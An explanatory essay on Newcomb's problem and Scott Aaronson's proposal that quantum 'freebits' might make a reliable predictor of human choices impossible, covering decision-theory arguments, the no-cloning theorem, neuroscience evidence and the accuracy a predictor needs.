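# Aaronson's freebits and the possibility of a reliable Newcomb predictor

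## Newcomb's problem and what Aaronson claims about its predictor

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. A person chooses between boxes of money, and the contents of one box depend on an earlier prediction of that choice. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. Most writers since then have assumed the predictor exists and argued over what the chooser should do. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who works on quantum computing, approaches the problem from physics in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He explores a picture in which some human choices are impossible to predict, even as probabilities. If it were true, it would bear directly on whether anyone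 could be the predictor.

### The payoffs and the case for each choice

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asked readers to imagine a being whose predictions of their choices they trust almost completely. This predictor has often predicted their choices and other people's, and as far as they know it has never been wrong. There are two boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other, which is opaque, contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the choice, the predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The chooser knows all this.

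| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers point out that the predictor is nearly always right, so people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000 and people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. In *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987), the philosopher of religion William Lane Craig calculates the average payoffs for a predictor who is right nine times in ten. One-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000.

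Two-boxers start from the fact that the predictor has already either put the million in the opaque box or left it empty. In either column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Nozick added a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind and who, whatever he sees, hopes you will take both boxes.

These arguments draw on two theories of rational choice. According to evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that is the best news about the outcome. Its adherents take one box, because one-boxing is excellent evidence that the box is full. According to causal decision theory, one should choose the act that causes the best expected outcome. Its adherents take both boxes, because nothing the chooser does now can cause the money to appear.

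Nozick supported the causal side with a case that he retold as a guest in Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, March 1974). A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines its carriers to scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be bad news about his genes. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to reason that the son should therefore play baseball, because his choice of career changes the evidence about the gene but not the gene itself. One-boxers then have to explain how Newcomb's problem differs. They also taunt two-boxers with the fact that one-boxers end up rich. David Lewis, a two-boxer, discussed this taunt in *Why Aincha Rich* (1981) and conceded a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep its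 own view of whether the riches prove anything.

Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Professional philosophers leaned the other way in a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, where 292 chose two boxes and 198 chose one, according to *Newcomb's Problem*, an essay on the blog Creature and Creator.

### The objection that no such predictor can exist

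Seventeen of the 148 letter-writers refused to play. Thirteen called the conditions of the problem impossible or inconsistent, and four held that the predictor cannot exist because its existence would lead to a contradiction. Another five proposed to cheat. Nozick found two separate complaints in the letters from those who refused, one about physics and the other about free will. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, objected that the predictor would have to know of every light signal due to reach the chooser's eyes, and so would need information that travels faster than light. The complaint about free will was that a decision is not a real choice if someone can predict it almost with certainty, yet the problem assumes a real choice.

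Nozick thought the free-will objection was hard to defend, since choices seem to be what the predictor predicts. He also distinguished determinism from predictability, which such objections conflate. Someone might predict a decision that no prior cause determined, for instance by seeing ahead in time, and a determined event might be unpredictable even in principle if the laws that govern it are uncomputable.

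An older argument for unpredictability did not rely on physics. The philosopher Michael Scriven imagined a person who wants above all to falsify any prediction of his actions. Scriven argued that keeping the prediction secret does not help, because this avoider may have the same data, laws and calculating power as the predictor, and can then repeat the calculation and do the opposite. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson pointed out that how much each must calculate depends on how much the other does. For any given avoider there may be a predictor with enough capacity to finish, and vice versa, but it does not follow that both can finish against each other, as Scriven's argument requires.

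George Schlesinger turned Newcomb's problem into such an argument in a 1974 paper, "The Unpredictability of Free Choices". Roy Sorensen reconstructs it in his doctoral thesis, *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox* (1982). Schlesinger made Nozick's onlooker a perfect well-wisher, who by definition always advises what is in your best interests. Whether he sees a million in the box or nothing, he silently advises you to take both boxes, so taking both is in your best interests. But Schlesinger also accepted the expected-value argument for taking one. A rational agent would therefore both take and not take the two boxes, so the story is impossible. In *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, Schlesinger (1977) then asked which element of the story is impossible. Placing two boxes before a player is plainly possible, so he rejected the predictor's great powers of prediction.

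He also applied the argument to fallible predictors. If a predictor does even slightly better than chance, one-boxing makes a full box a little more likely, and the sums of money can always be adjusted so that one-boxing has the higher expected value. The same contradiction follows, so the argument rules out this predictor too. This is a reason to distrust the argument, since people predict one another's choices better than chance every day.

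Critics of Schlesinger's argument attacked the well-wisher and the supposed deadlock. Craig observed that "you would do better to take both" is true only if one holds the contents of the box fixed while imagining a different choice. If one instead holds the predictor's accuracy fixed, the well-wisher who sees a million should conclude that his friend is about to take one box, and that the million would not be there if the friend were going to take both. Craig had a stake in this, because he was defending God's foreknowledge of free actions. Sorensen also kept the predictor, but resolved the deadlock in favor of two-boxing. He argued that a one-boxer who knew his final decision before acting on it would know that the million was in the box, and would then have every reason to take both, so the argument for one-boxing undermines itself. Schlesinger showed that two principles of choice conflict,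 but both replies exploit the fact that one can resolve this conflict by giving up a principle, without declaring the predictor impossible.

The idea that Newcomb's problem is defective still has defenders. Maitzen and Wilson argue that its description leads to a regress, so nobody can understand the problem, let alone solve it.

### The blog post and the lecture

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a post on his blog, Aaronson divided people into one-boxers, two-boxers and "Wittgensteins", who take the "boring way out" by calling the setup contradictory. He had once been a Wittgenstein himself, he wrote, but now had a reason to take one box. A predictor good enough for the job would in effect be running a copy of you, he argued, and you could not tell whether you were the copy. This argument depends on such a predictor being possible.

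The comments under the post date it to 11 November 2005. Aaronson's announcement of a later lecture, *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, also places it in 2005, so the 2006 date in a footnote to the 2013 essay is a mistake. When a reader suggested in the comments that the influence of the environment might rule out a predictor, Aaronson called the position defensible but said it was no fun to keep rejecting the premises of thought experiments. When a reader brought up quantum randomness, he answered that the predictor needs only the probabilities of your choices. He then remarked in passing that perhaps it could not learn the state of your brain without violating the no-cloning theorem, an early form of the idea behind the 2013 essay.

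In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the audience voted nine for one box, one for both and nine for calling the question meaningless, with many people voting twice. Aaronson announced that the consensus matched his own view that the question is meaningless and that you should take one box. He again accepted the premise that the predictor exists, because "we should try to be good sports". A student raised what amounts to Scriven's avoider, asking what would happen if you had a machine that simulated you and you did whatever the simulation did not. Aaronson agreed that the predictor would then be in trouble, but replied that you don't have a copy of the predictor's computer.

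Later in the lecture, while discussing teleportation to Mars, he asked whether anyone could copy the information in a brain. Everything needed to predict a person, at least as probabilities, might lie in large-scale features such as the strengths of the connections between neurons, which one could presumably copy. Or some of it might lie in microscopic quantum states, which one could not copy. He said that experiment could in principle answer this question. In the lecture he treated it separately from Newcomb's problem, but in the 2013 essay he connects the two by asking whether physics permits the predictor that he had earlier granted for the sake of argument.

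### Uncertainty without probabilities

The obvious way to defeat a predictor is to flip a coin, and it doesn't work. Nozick blocked it by decree: if the predictor foresees a random choice, the opaque box stays empty. Aaronson blocked it with arithmetic in both the post and the lecture. Suppose you take one box with probability *p*, and the predictor, knowing *p*, fills the opaque box with the same probability. Your expected payoff is

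1,000,000*p*² + 1,001,000*p*(1 − *p*) + 1,000(1 − *p*)² = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*).

The sum is largest when *p* = 1, which means always one-boxing. The predictor therefore only needs to know your probabilities, not your actual choice. Ordinary quantum randomness has exact probabilities, so it gives a chooser no more protection than the coin.

Only a different kind of uncertainty would pose a serious problem for the predictor, one that nobody can reliably express as a single probability distribution. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s. Aaronson's essay contrasts a digit of the Dow Jones stock average with contact with extraterrestrials. Nobody knows a trailing digit of tomorrow's average, but almost everyone would give each of the ten possibilities about one chance in ten, and past records would support them. Contact with extraterrestrials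 has no past record and no agreed model, so two well-informed people might give probabilities that differ a thousandfold, with nothing to show which was more accurate.

Many statisticians would say that the difference is only one of degree, because anyone forced to bet on extraterrestrials would have to name some odds. A student raised a similar objection in the lecture, insisting that physical events are either determined or random. Aaronson replied that computer scientists reason all the time about things that are neither. For example, an algorithm must work on any input, and its designer need not have a probability distribution over the inputs. The student's colleague asked a better question, which was whether one could recover the probabilities by running the same person many times and counting the results. Aaronson answered that we can't run repeated trials in real life. The strength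 of that answer depends on whether someone could create such trials by copying the person and watching the copies choose.

### Why nobody can copy an unknown qubit

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in any state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the amplitudes α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². It also leaves the qubit in the state |0⟩ or |1⟩, matching the result, so one measurement yields a single bit and α and β can no longer be recovered from the qubit.

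The no-cloning theorem is the result that no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Its proof takes a few lines. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. Given |0⟩, it must produce |0⟩|0⟩, and given |1⟩, it must produce |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that the result for a sum of states is the sum of the results for each. Given α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, the machine must therefore produce

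α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

Two separate copies of the original would instead be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

These expressions agree only if αβ = 0, that is, if the qubit started as |0⟩ or |1⟩, so the copier fails for every other state.

The theorem still allows anyone who knows α and β to prepare as many such qubits as they like. Ordinary digital information, which consists of 0s and 1s, can be copied freely, and an unknown state can be moved elsewhere if the original is destroyed. But no one can make a thousand copies of a single unknown qubit and measure them to learn its probabilities.

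### What the 2013 essay claims

Newcomb's problem is a minor part of the essay, coming up in section 2.5, where Aaronson answers a reader who sees nothing troubling about copying a brain into a computer. He replies that if people could copy minds, several philosophical puzzles would become practical problems. They include whether to let a machine transmit you to Mars and destroy the original, how to bet if you might be any one of several identical copies, and what to do in front of Newcomb's two boxes if you might be the predictor's simulation.

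Aaronson treats these puzzles as a reason to find out whether physics allows the copies. An argument in Schlesinger's style would conclude from them that copying must be impossible. Aaronson denies that they are evidence against copying, since physics could allow it even if it left us with awkward decisions.

Aaronson's possible obstacle to a reliable predictor is the freebit, a two-level quantum system whose most complete possible physical description still involves Knightian uncertainty. Freebits left over from the early universe might, through the chemistry of the brain, influence what a person decides. He credits the philosopher Carl Hoefer, the physicist Cristi Stoica and Alan Turing with the general approach, which is to look for freedom in the universe's initial conditions and leave its laws alone. In the abstract he describes himself as sceptical of the picture, and he defends it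 only as "sensible" and "falsifiable". A machine that scanned people's brains without harming them and forecast their choices with well-calibrated probabilities would refute it.

Aaronson's essay does not prove that Newcomb's predictor cannot exist, though people sometimes credit him with such a proof. The no-cloning theorem is proved, but it applies to unknown quantum states. It rules out predicting a person's choices only if those choices depend on such states in a way that no cruder measurement could capture. Aaronson treats whether brains work this way as an open empirical question.

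## How freebits could make a reliable predictor impossible

Aaronson's freebit picture describes one way in which physics might produce choices whose probabilities no predictor could learn.

### Choosers who randomize

In Aaronson's coin-flip calculation, the predictor fills the opaque box with the chooser's own probability of one-boxing, *p*. Suppose it fills the box with some probability *q* instead, independently of how the chooser's coin lands. The expected payoff is

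1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *p*).

For any fixed *q*, the chooser expects more money from a lower *p*, which is the two-boxer's argument. But if the predictor matches *q* to *p*, each extra percentage point of one-boxing adds $9,990 to the expected payoff, so the chooser does best by always taking one box.

This result depends on the rule for filling the box. Suppose the predictor instead fills it whenever *p* is above one half. Someone with *p* = 0.51 then always finds the million, and averages 0.51 × $1,000,000 + 0.49 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,490. That is $490 more than they would get by always one-boxing, and the predictor is wrong about them 49% of the time. The derivation therefore shows only that a predictor who knows *p* can choose a rule that makes randomizing no better than always one-boxing.

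Nozick's rule of leaving the box empty for randomizers is harsher, since they can never get more than $1,000. The Arbital entry *Newcomb's Problem* objects that this makes the payoff depend on how people decide, not only on what they choose, and suggests a predictor that can foresee coin flips. The rule also covers only conscious randomizing, such as choosing by the colour of the next object you see. It does not apply to someone who deliberates normally with a noisy brain, so the predictor still needs the probabilities of that person's choices.

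Physicists can calculate the probabilities of quantum events, such as the chance that a radioactive atom will decay in any interval. Aaronson imagines a robot that takes its random numbers from decaying atoms. He thinks it obviously would not lose its free will if someone replaced the atoms with a program that imitates them.

The predictor has a serious problem only if it cannot learn *p*. Suppose it can establish only that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Any *q* it picks could then differ from *p* by 0.2 or more, and no further measurement will narrow the range.

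### The Bayesian objection

Some Bayesians deny that anyone is ever unable to assign a probability to an event, since people forced to bet must name some odds. Aaronson replies that this argument assumes a rational person must be willing to take one side of any bet, which many people doubt. He adds that two rational Bayesians can start from different probabilities, so Bayesian theory does not supply a correct probability for every event.

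The second answer matters more for Newcomb's problem, because a reliable predictor needs odds that match what people do. One can force a predictor to give odds, such as a 30% chance that someone will take one box, but nothing guarantees that 30% of the people assigned that chance will take one box.

A more ambitious Bayesian specifies the right starting odds, using the universal prior from algorithmic information theory. This prior gives each possible process a probability proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the length in bits of a computer program that describes it. A predictor that starts with this prior and updates on a long series of yes-or-no choices will eventually forecast almost as well as one that knew the right program from the start. The number of serious mistakes it makes is at most roughly proportional to that program's length.

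Aaronson accepts the theorem but thinks the limit is too loose to be useful. If a brain's program takes 10¹⁴ bits, about one for each synapse (a connection between neurons), that comes to some 40,000 bits for every second of an 80-year life, so the predictor could keep making mistakes until the person dies. However, this is a worst case, and real people may be far easier to learn. A predictor that could scan the synapses would also not have to infer them from behaviour, so the dispute depends on what a scan could reveal.

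### What counts as predicting someone

In an appendix, Aaronson gives a formal definition in which a predictor *P* studies a system *S* from time 0 to time *t*, knowing only that *S* belongs to some class *C*, such as human beings. *P* may interview *S* or send tiny robots to scan its brain. It may not kill *S*, which would make prediction trivial, or replace its neurons with microchips. *P* also receives a running copy of the inputs to *S* that anyone could reasonably monitor, such as the signals in the optic nerve and the hormones in the blood.

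At time *t* the predictor must commit itself. For the future inputs *I*, it gives a probability distribution *E* over all of *S*'s future behaviour *B*. The true distribution *D* is the one that a godlike intelligence would give if it knew the exact physical state of *S* and its surroundings. *P* is a (*t*, ε, δ)-predictor for *C* if, for every *S* in *C*, with probability at least 1 − δ over random future inputs,

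‖*E*(*B* | *I*) − *D*(*B* | *I*)‖ < ε.

The bars stand for variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the two probabilities for each outcome. With two outcomes, it equals the error in the predicted probability. If the true chance of one-boxing is 60% and the predictor gives 70%, the distance is 0.1. So ε limits the size of the error, and δ limits how often the error may exceed ε.

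A class is mechanistic if, for every ε and δ above zero, some predictor meets the standard after some finite time, and free otherwise. Digital computers are mechanistic even when they contain a quantum random-number generator, because an observer can read their memory and calculate the probabilities of the generator's outputs.

The definition fits Newcomb's problem only loosely. It sets no limit on *t*, so people would count as mechanistic even if the predictor had to watch them for 10¹⁰⁰ years. It also requires forecasts of everything a person will ever do, while Newcomb's predictor has to forecast only one choice. People might be free in this sense because nobody can forecast what they will have for dessert, but still be completely predictable when choosing between one box and two. The uncertainty rules out a reliable predictor only if it affects that choice.

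Aaronson wants the list of monitored inputs to be as long as possible, because any system would count as free if the predictor couldn't see what drives it. He leaves out the exact quantum state of each photon that strikes the brain, because he sees no way to monitor it without something as drastic as replacing the neurons.

### Where freebits could come from

Predicting the future requires both the laws of physics and the initial conditions. The known laws do not determine the universe's initial state, or even give probabilities for it. Aaronson thinks the initial state is the only source of Knightian uncertainty in current physics that could be both fundamental and relevant to human choices.

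A freebit must be a qubit because a predictor could read an ordinary bit without changing it, even if the bit had survived from the Big Bang and nothing else in the universe revealed its value. An unknown qubit does not allow this, because measurement generally disturbs it and nobody can copy it first.

Physicists use a density matrix to describe a qubit they know only partly. The matrix is a small table of numbers that gives the probability of every measurement result. Aaronson describes a freebit by a set of such matrices, without specifying which is right. The set must be convex, meaning that if it contains ρ and σ, it also contains every mixture αρ + (1 − α)σ with α between 0 and 1. This is because if either of two processes might have produced the qubit, a random choice between them might have produced it too.

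Most unknown qubits are not freebits. A qubit does not qualify if it has a past macroscopic determinant, an earlier classical fact that fixes the probabilities of the later quantum event and that a predictor could have measured without disturbance. Aaronson imagines a beam of light whose photons are polarized almost at random, with a slight vertical bias that drifts for no known reason. Freebits might be responsible, but then someone finds that the beam comes from a laser in the next room and that the laser's drift accounts for the bias. The laser's condition is a past macroscopic determinant, because a predictor could have measured it and calculated the photons' probabilities, even if freebits caused the laser to drift.

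A freebit must have no such determinant anywhere in its history, which excludes most of what reaches a human brain. Sunlight comes from the sun, whose physics is well understood. Other particles come from sources such as supernovae or the earth's core, which would probably be determinants too.

The cosmic microwave background is a better candidate. Many photons in this radiation, which was emitted about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, seem to have kept their quantum states ever since, and they interact readily with matter. But the hot gas that emitted them might itself be a past macroscopic determinant. Another problem is that someone deep in a mine would receive almost none of this radiation but would presumably not become predictable. Aaronson concludes that the background radiation could supply at most some of the freebits. A full answer would have to list every route by which a quantum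 state could travel from the early universe to a person, which he says he cannot do.

The physicist Victor Stenger argues that the universe began so hot that its initial state was essentially random. If he is right, anything left over from that state has ordinary probabilities, and the predictor can treat it like a coin. Aaronson replies that a fully random state would have had maximum entropy, a measure of disorder, whereas the second law of thermodynamics implies that entropy was at its lowest then. Stenger answers that the entropy was the maximum possible for such a small universe. But if the number of possible states grew as the universe expanded, physics would not be reversible, and quantum mechanics requires it to be. Aaronson sides with the physicists Sean Carroll and Roger Penrose, who think the early order lay in the gravitational field, in a form physicists do not yet fully understand.

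This reply weakens Stenger's argument but gives little support to freebits, because order hidden in the early gravitational field need not have ended up in particles that affect a brain.

### Whether choices would have to affect the past

If a choice today depends on a freebit, the choice correlates with the state of the universe at the Big Bang, which sounds absurd. Aaronson borrows a response from Carl Hoefer. The basic equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so they are consistent with saying that your brain absorbed certain photons yesterday because you were going to eat tuna casserole today.

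Unlimited backward causation would let someone claim that the dinosaurs died out so that he could go bowling. Aaronson therefore allows backward causes to act only on microfacts, which are facts about quantum states that nobody could have learned without the risk of disturbing them. He also forbids a microfact with a later cause from causing anything else, which prevents loops.

One-boxers cannot use this backward causation to explain how their choice fills the box. Anyone could look inside without disturbing the money, so the contents are not a microfact and a later choice cannot cause them. If unknowable quantum states influence people's choices, the predictor fails even if every cause comes before its effect. Backward causation matters only to someone who also wants to say that the choice was the person's own.

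### From a single particle to a decision

Aaronson sketches how a freebit might change a decision if it reached the brain. An electron absorbs a photon, which slightly shifts a few molecules near an ion channel, a pore that lets charged atoms through a neuron's membrane. The channel opens when it would otherwise have stayed shut, the neuron fires, and other neurons fire in response. This process is chaotic in the technical sense that tiny differences grow into large ones.

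The photon's effect must grow quickly. Aaronson suggests that a ten-second delay between the quantum event and the neural activity would be acceptable, but a year-long one would not. The photon must also leave no other large-scale trace, or the predictor could read that trace without disturbing the brain.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor must fill the box before the person chooses. Once a freebit has changed which neurons fire, its effect is large-scale, and a good enough scanner could read it. Only freebits that the brain amplifies after the box is filled can make the prediction wrong, so a predictor that fills the box just before the choice is less likely to err.

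The weather is chaotic too, and few people would call it free. Aaronson imagines a computer that knows the position and motion of every molecule in the atmosphere as precisely as quantum mechanics allows, and gives a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a date next year. One more butterfly could change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23%, which already averages over the effects of millions of other butterflies. He thinks brains may be different because a neuron fires only when its inputs pass a threshold. Most molecular changes would then do nothing, but a few would alter the whole pattern of firing.

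This contrast is plausible but unproven. Ordinary molecular noise also constantly pushes neurons over their thresholds. If that noise already makes a choice 60–40, a freebit may be just another small disturbance that affects the outcome without changing the odds. The freebit picture needs evidence that a microscopic event can change the odds themselves.

### What experiments and simulations have found

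The most direct recent evidence comes from mice. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used focused light to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of six awake, resting animals. They targeted 54 neurons, in about 100 to 150 trials each, while recording roughly 100 to 300 neighbours. The light typically added one to seven spikes (the electrical pulses neurons use to signal), which is within the normal range of spontaneous activity. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbours fired more and fewer than 1% fired less. The response grew roughly as the number of added spikes to the power 0.28, so doubling the spikes raised it by only about a fifth.

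That is easily fast enough for the freebit picture. But a spike is a large event compared with a single photon, so the experiment began several steps after a freebit would have to act. The mice were also not making a decision. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026) point out in their commentary, *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, that the network responded differently to added spikes and to spontaneous ones, for reasons that are "still mysterious". A spike caused by the brain's own noise might therefore have a different effect than an added one would.

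They also cite a 2010 experiment in which London and colleagues concluded that the cortex is very noisy and probably encodes information in firing rates. That would be a problem for the freebit idea, because any one spike would tend to have little effect in a brain that relies on average rates.

In a simulation, researchers can repeat the same history with one change. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) reports two runs of a network of 3.5 million neurons that used identical random numbers, except that one neuron fired an extra spike in one run. In less than 50 milliseconds, the runs differed in every area of the simulated cortex. However, an area counted as different if it had even one extra or missing spike, so this does not show that the simulated brain would have decided anything differently.

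Other simulations suggest that the brain can limit the effects of chaos. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2018), in *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability*, repeatedly ran a model of a small piece of cortex from identical starting conditions, switching off different sources of noise. Any remaining noise made the runs diverge, at a speed that depended mainly on randomness at the synapses. Yet input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, could overcome the chaos and make spike timing reliable, though not perfectly. The full paper, *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), acknowledges that the model omits ion-channel noise, which could shift spike timing by several milliseconds in long nerve fibres.

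Aaronson imagines a photon affecting an ion channel, and ion channels do open and close randomly. O'Donnell and van Rossum (2014), in *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels*, explain that this makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate and sometimes triggers spontaneous spikes. They add that most results in this field come from simulations and that theorists disagree about which type of channel contributes most. According to *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology*, a 2021 review, random channel activity can determine whether a neuron fires. In a model of hormone-secreting cells, described in *Ion channel noise shapes the electrical activity of endocrine cells* (2020), it turned single spikes into bursts and vice versa.

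None of this work establishes that the noise comes from quantum effects, because heat also jostles molecules. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told the philosopher Mark Balaguer, whom Aaronson quotes, that nobody yet knows how much of the randomness in neurons comes from amplified quantum fluctuations and how much from classical physics.

Even if all of it turned out to be quantum, that would not be evidence for freebits. Neuroscientists model ion channels with definite probabilities of opening and closing, and the predictor needs only definite probabilities. None of these studies looked for evidence of Knightian uncertainty. For that, forecasts of people's choices would have to stay badly calibrated however much the predictor measured, and physicists would have to trace the remaining error to quantum states with no past macroscopic determinant.

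### What would refute the picture

A brain scanner that made well-calibrated forecasts of people's choices would refute the freebit picture, but Aaronson does not treat the partial predictability people already show as evidence against it. The picture would also fail if physicists found a simple description of the universe's initial quantum state and could use it to calculate the probabilities of future events on Earth.

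Neuroscientists could undermine the freebit idea by showing that microscopic events take too long to affect what a person does, or that they leave other traces along the way. Aaronson compares this to the search for supersymmetry, a theory that predicts new particles. Its supporters can always say that the particles will appear at the next higher energy, just as a believer in freebits can always say that they take longer to act than anyone has tested. Each longer delay makes the idea less useful. If freebits needed a year to influence a decision, a predictor that scanned the brain an hour beforehand could read nearly all of their effects.

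Physicists might settle the question without studying human decisions. If every photon or other particle that could tip a neuron has a past macroscopic determinant, then a predictor that measured those determinants in time could calculate the probabilities of any choice. Human decisions would then be no freer than the decay of a radioactive atom, whose probabilities can also be calculated.

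## Whether an imperfect predictor is enough

Freebits would at most limit how often a predictor is right, and Newcomb's problem may not need a very reliable one. Readers raised this objection soon after Aaronson's essay appeared. In *[link] Scott Aaronson on free will*, a 2013 discussion on the rationality forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that the predictor only has to be good enough for one-boxers to end up richer on average than two-boxers, and that people already predict each other that well. Another commenter had argued with Aaronson on his blog that he overstated how precisely a predictor must measure someone. Aaronson had granted part of the objection in his lecture, saying that a predictor who is right 90% of the time still produces a paradox.

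### The accuracy at which one-boxing pays

Let *a* be the probability that the opaque box is full if you take one box, and *b* the probability that it is full if you take both. Evidential decision theorists compare 1,000,000*a* with 1,000,000*b* + 1,000, so they take one box when

*a* − *b* > 0.001.

One-boxing must raise the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the predictor has the same accuracy *R* for one-boxers and two-boxers, then *a* = *R* and *b* = 1 − *R*, and the condition becomes *R* > 0.5005. The statistician Radford Neal derives the same threshold, 50.05%, in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026).

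The predictor's overall success rate can be misleading. If 99% of people take one box, a predictor that fills the box for everyone is right 99% of the time. But then *a* and *b* are both 1, so one-boxing is no evidence about whether the box is full.

The threshold is so low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the other. If the smaller box holds *s* dollars, the condition becomes *R* > ½ + *s*/2,000,000. With $900,000 in the smaller box, the predictor must be right more than 95% of the time.

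Now suppose that freebits sway a share *q* of choices, equally often among one-boxers and two-boxers, and that the predictor is right about 99% of the rest. If it is right about half of the swayed choices, its accuracy is 0.99(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*. This stays above 50.05% until *q* reaches about 99.9%. If it is always wrong about the swayed choices, its accuracy is 0.99(1 − *q*), and one-boxing pays until *q* reaches about 49.4%. Larger sums in the small box leave much less room for error:

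| Small box | Accuracy needed | Largest *q* if swayed forecasts are right half the time | Largest *q* if they are always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50.05% | 99.9% | 49.4% |
| $100,000 | 55% | 89.8% | 44.4% |
| $900,000 | 95% | 8.2% | 4.0% |

On the freebit picture, nobody could know in advance how often the predictor would be right about the choices that freebits sway. At worst, it would be wrong about all of them. So with the usual payoffs, evidential decision theorists can ignore this uncertainty as long as freebits sway fewer than 49.4% of choices.

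### When the average does not apply to you

The share *q* describes a population, so someone who knows that a freebit is swaying their own choice should not rely on *q*. If the predictor is right about such choices half the time, one-boxing gives no evidence about what is in the opaque box, and even an evidential decision theorist should take both boxes. If the predictor is always wrong about such choices, two-boxers get $1,001,000 and one-boxers get nothing.

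It is hard to see how anyone could know this. Aaronson wrote in the LessWrong discussion that people will never learn by introspection whether their minds can be copied, and a freebit's effect on a neuron would presumably be just as hard to notice. A chooser might have weaker evidence, such as feeling evenly torn, and should then replace *q* with their own probability of being swayed.

Private knowledge is a problem even without freebits. Neal therefore requires that nothing you know about yourself change the probability that the predictor is right, given your choice. In one of his calculations, a predictor is right 70% of the time overall, but you know you belong to a fifth of the population that it does not distinguish from the rest. You should then give its forecast of you only about a 56% chance of being right. That is still above the threshold of 50.05%, but it would not be high enough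 if the small box held $200,000. Neal adds that you can easily imagine being an exception if a predictor is right 90% of the time, but this is harder to believe if it is right 99.99% of the time.

### How predictable people are

In a brain-scanning experiment that Aaronson discusses, Soon and colleagues predicted which of two buttons a person would press at least four seconds in advance, and were right about 60% of the time. Aaronson points out that he once did better without a scanner. He wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next by looking for patterns in their previous presses, and it was right about 70% of the time. It was right exactly half the time about one student, who said he "just used his free will." Aaronson said in the lecture that he could not beat the program himself, even though he knew how it worked.

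These figures measure different things. The program works because people are bad at choosing randomly, while the scanner detects brain activity that precedes a particular press. Soon and colleagues argued that long gaps between presses kept earlier choices from explaining their result. Aaronson would still like to see the scanner compared with a program that uses only the earlier presses. Neither method has to predict what someone will choose after thinking hard about Newcomb's problem.

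A 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky, which Neal describes, came closer. Forty people first answered dozens of questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. The experimenters then offered them a Newcomb problem for points, and falsely claimed that a program had already predicted their choice from their answers. Sixty-five percent took one box. The experimenters later found a simple rule that would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers from their earlier answers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

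Neal argues that someone could build a useful predictor today from ordinary facts about people, such as their education and where they were born. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that always predicts the majority choice of a person's group correctly identifies 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. One-boxing then raises the probability of a full box by about 63 percentage points, over 600 times the increase evidential decision theorists require to favor one-boxing.

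The hard part is learning how each group behaves. People may not do what they say they would, so the predictor would have to convince a sample of them that they were playing for real. It would also have to repeat this until the accuracy it advertised matched the accuracy it achieved. Neal concedes that this would be expensive and unethical, but it would not require a brain scan, and freebits could not prevent it.

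Aaronson accepts that people are partly predictable. If they weren't, he writes, advertisers and demagogues would have nothing to exploit. He distinguishes this partial predictability from the kind that lets astronomers predict a comet's path. He imagines a machine that predicts what people will order for dinner and which socks they will pick, but is regularly wrong about the decisions that change their lives. He thinks most people would still feel about as free as before, but that this would change if a machine could predict their choices a full minute ahead with 99% accuracy.

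One commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that accuracy alone cannot settle this question. Anyone can predict with near certainty that a person will choose cake over a kick in the teeth, and nobody feels less free because of it. The commenter thought it would be more damaging to Aaronson's view if a crude brain scan could predict a choice with no obvious right answer 60% of the time. Another replied that Aaronson places the unpredictability at a microscopic scale, where it would look like noise to a scanner. The second commenter is right that 60% accuracy is compatible with freebits, since they might account for some of the 40% of predictions that fail.

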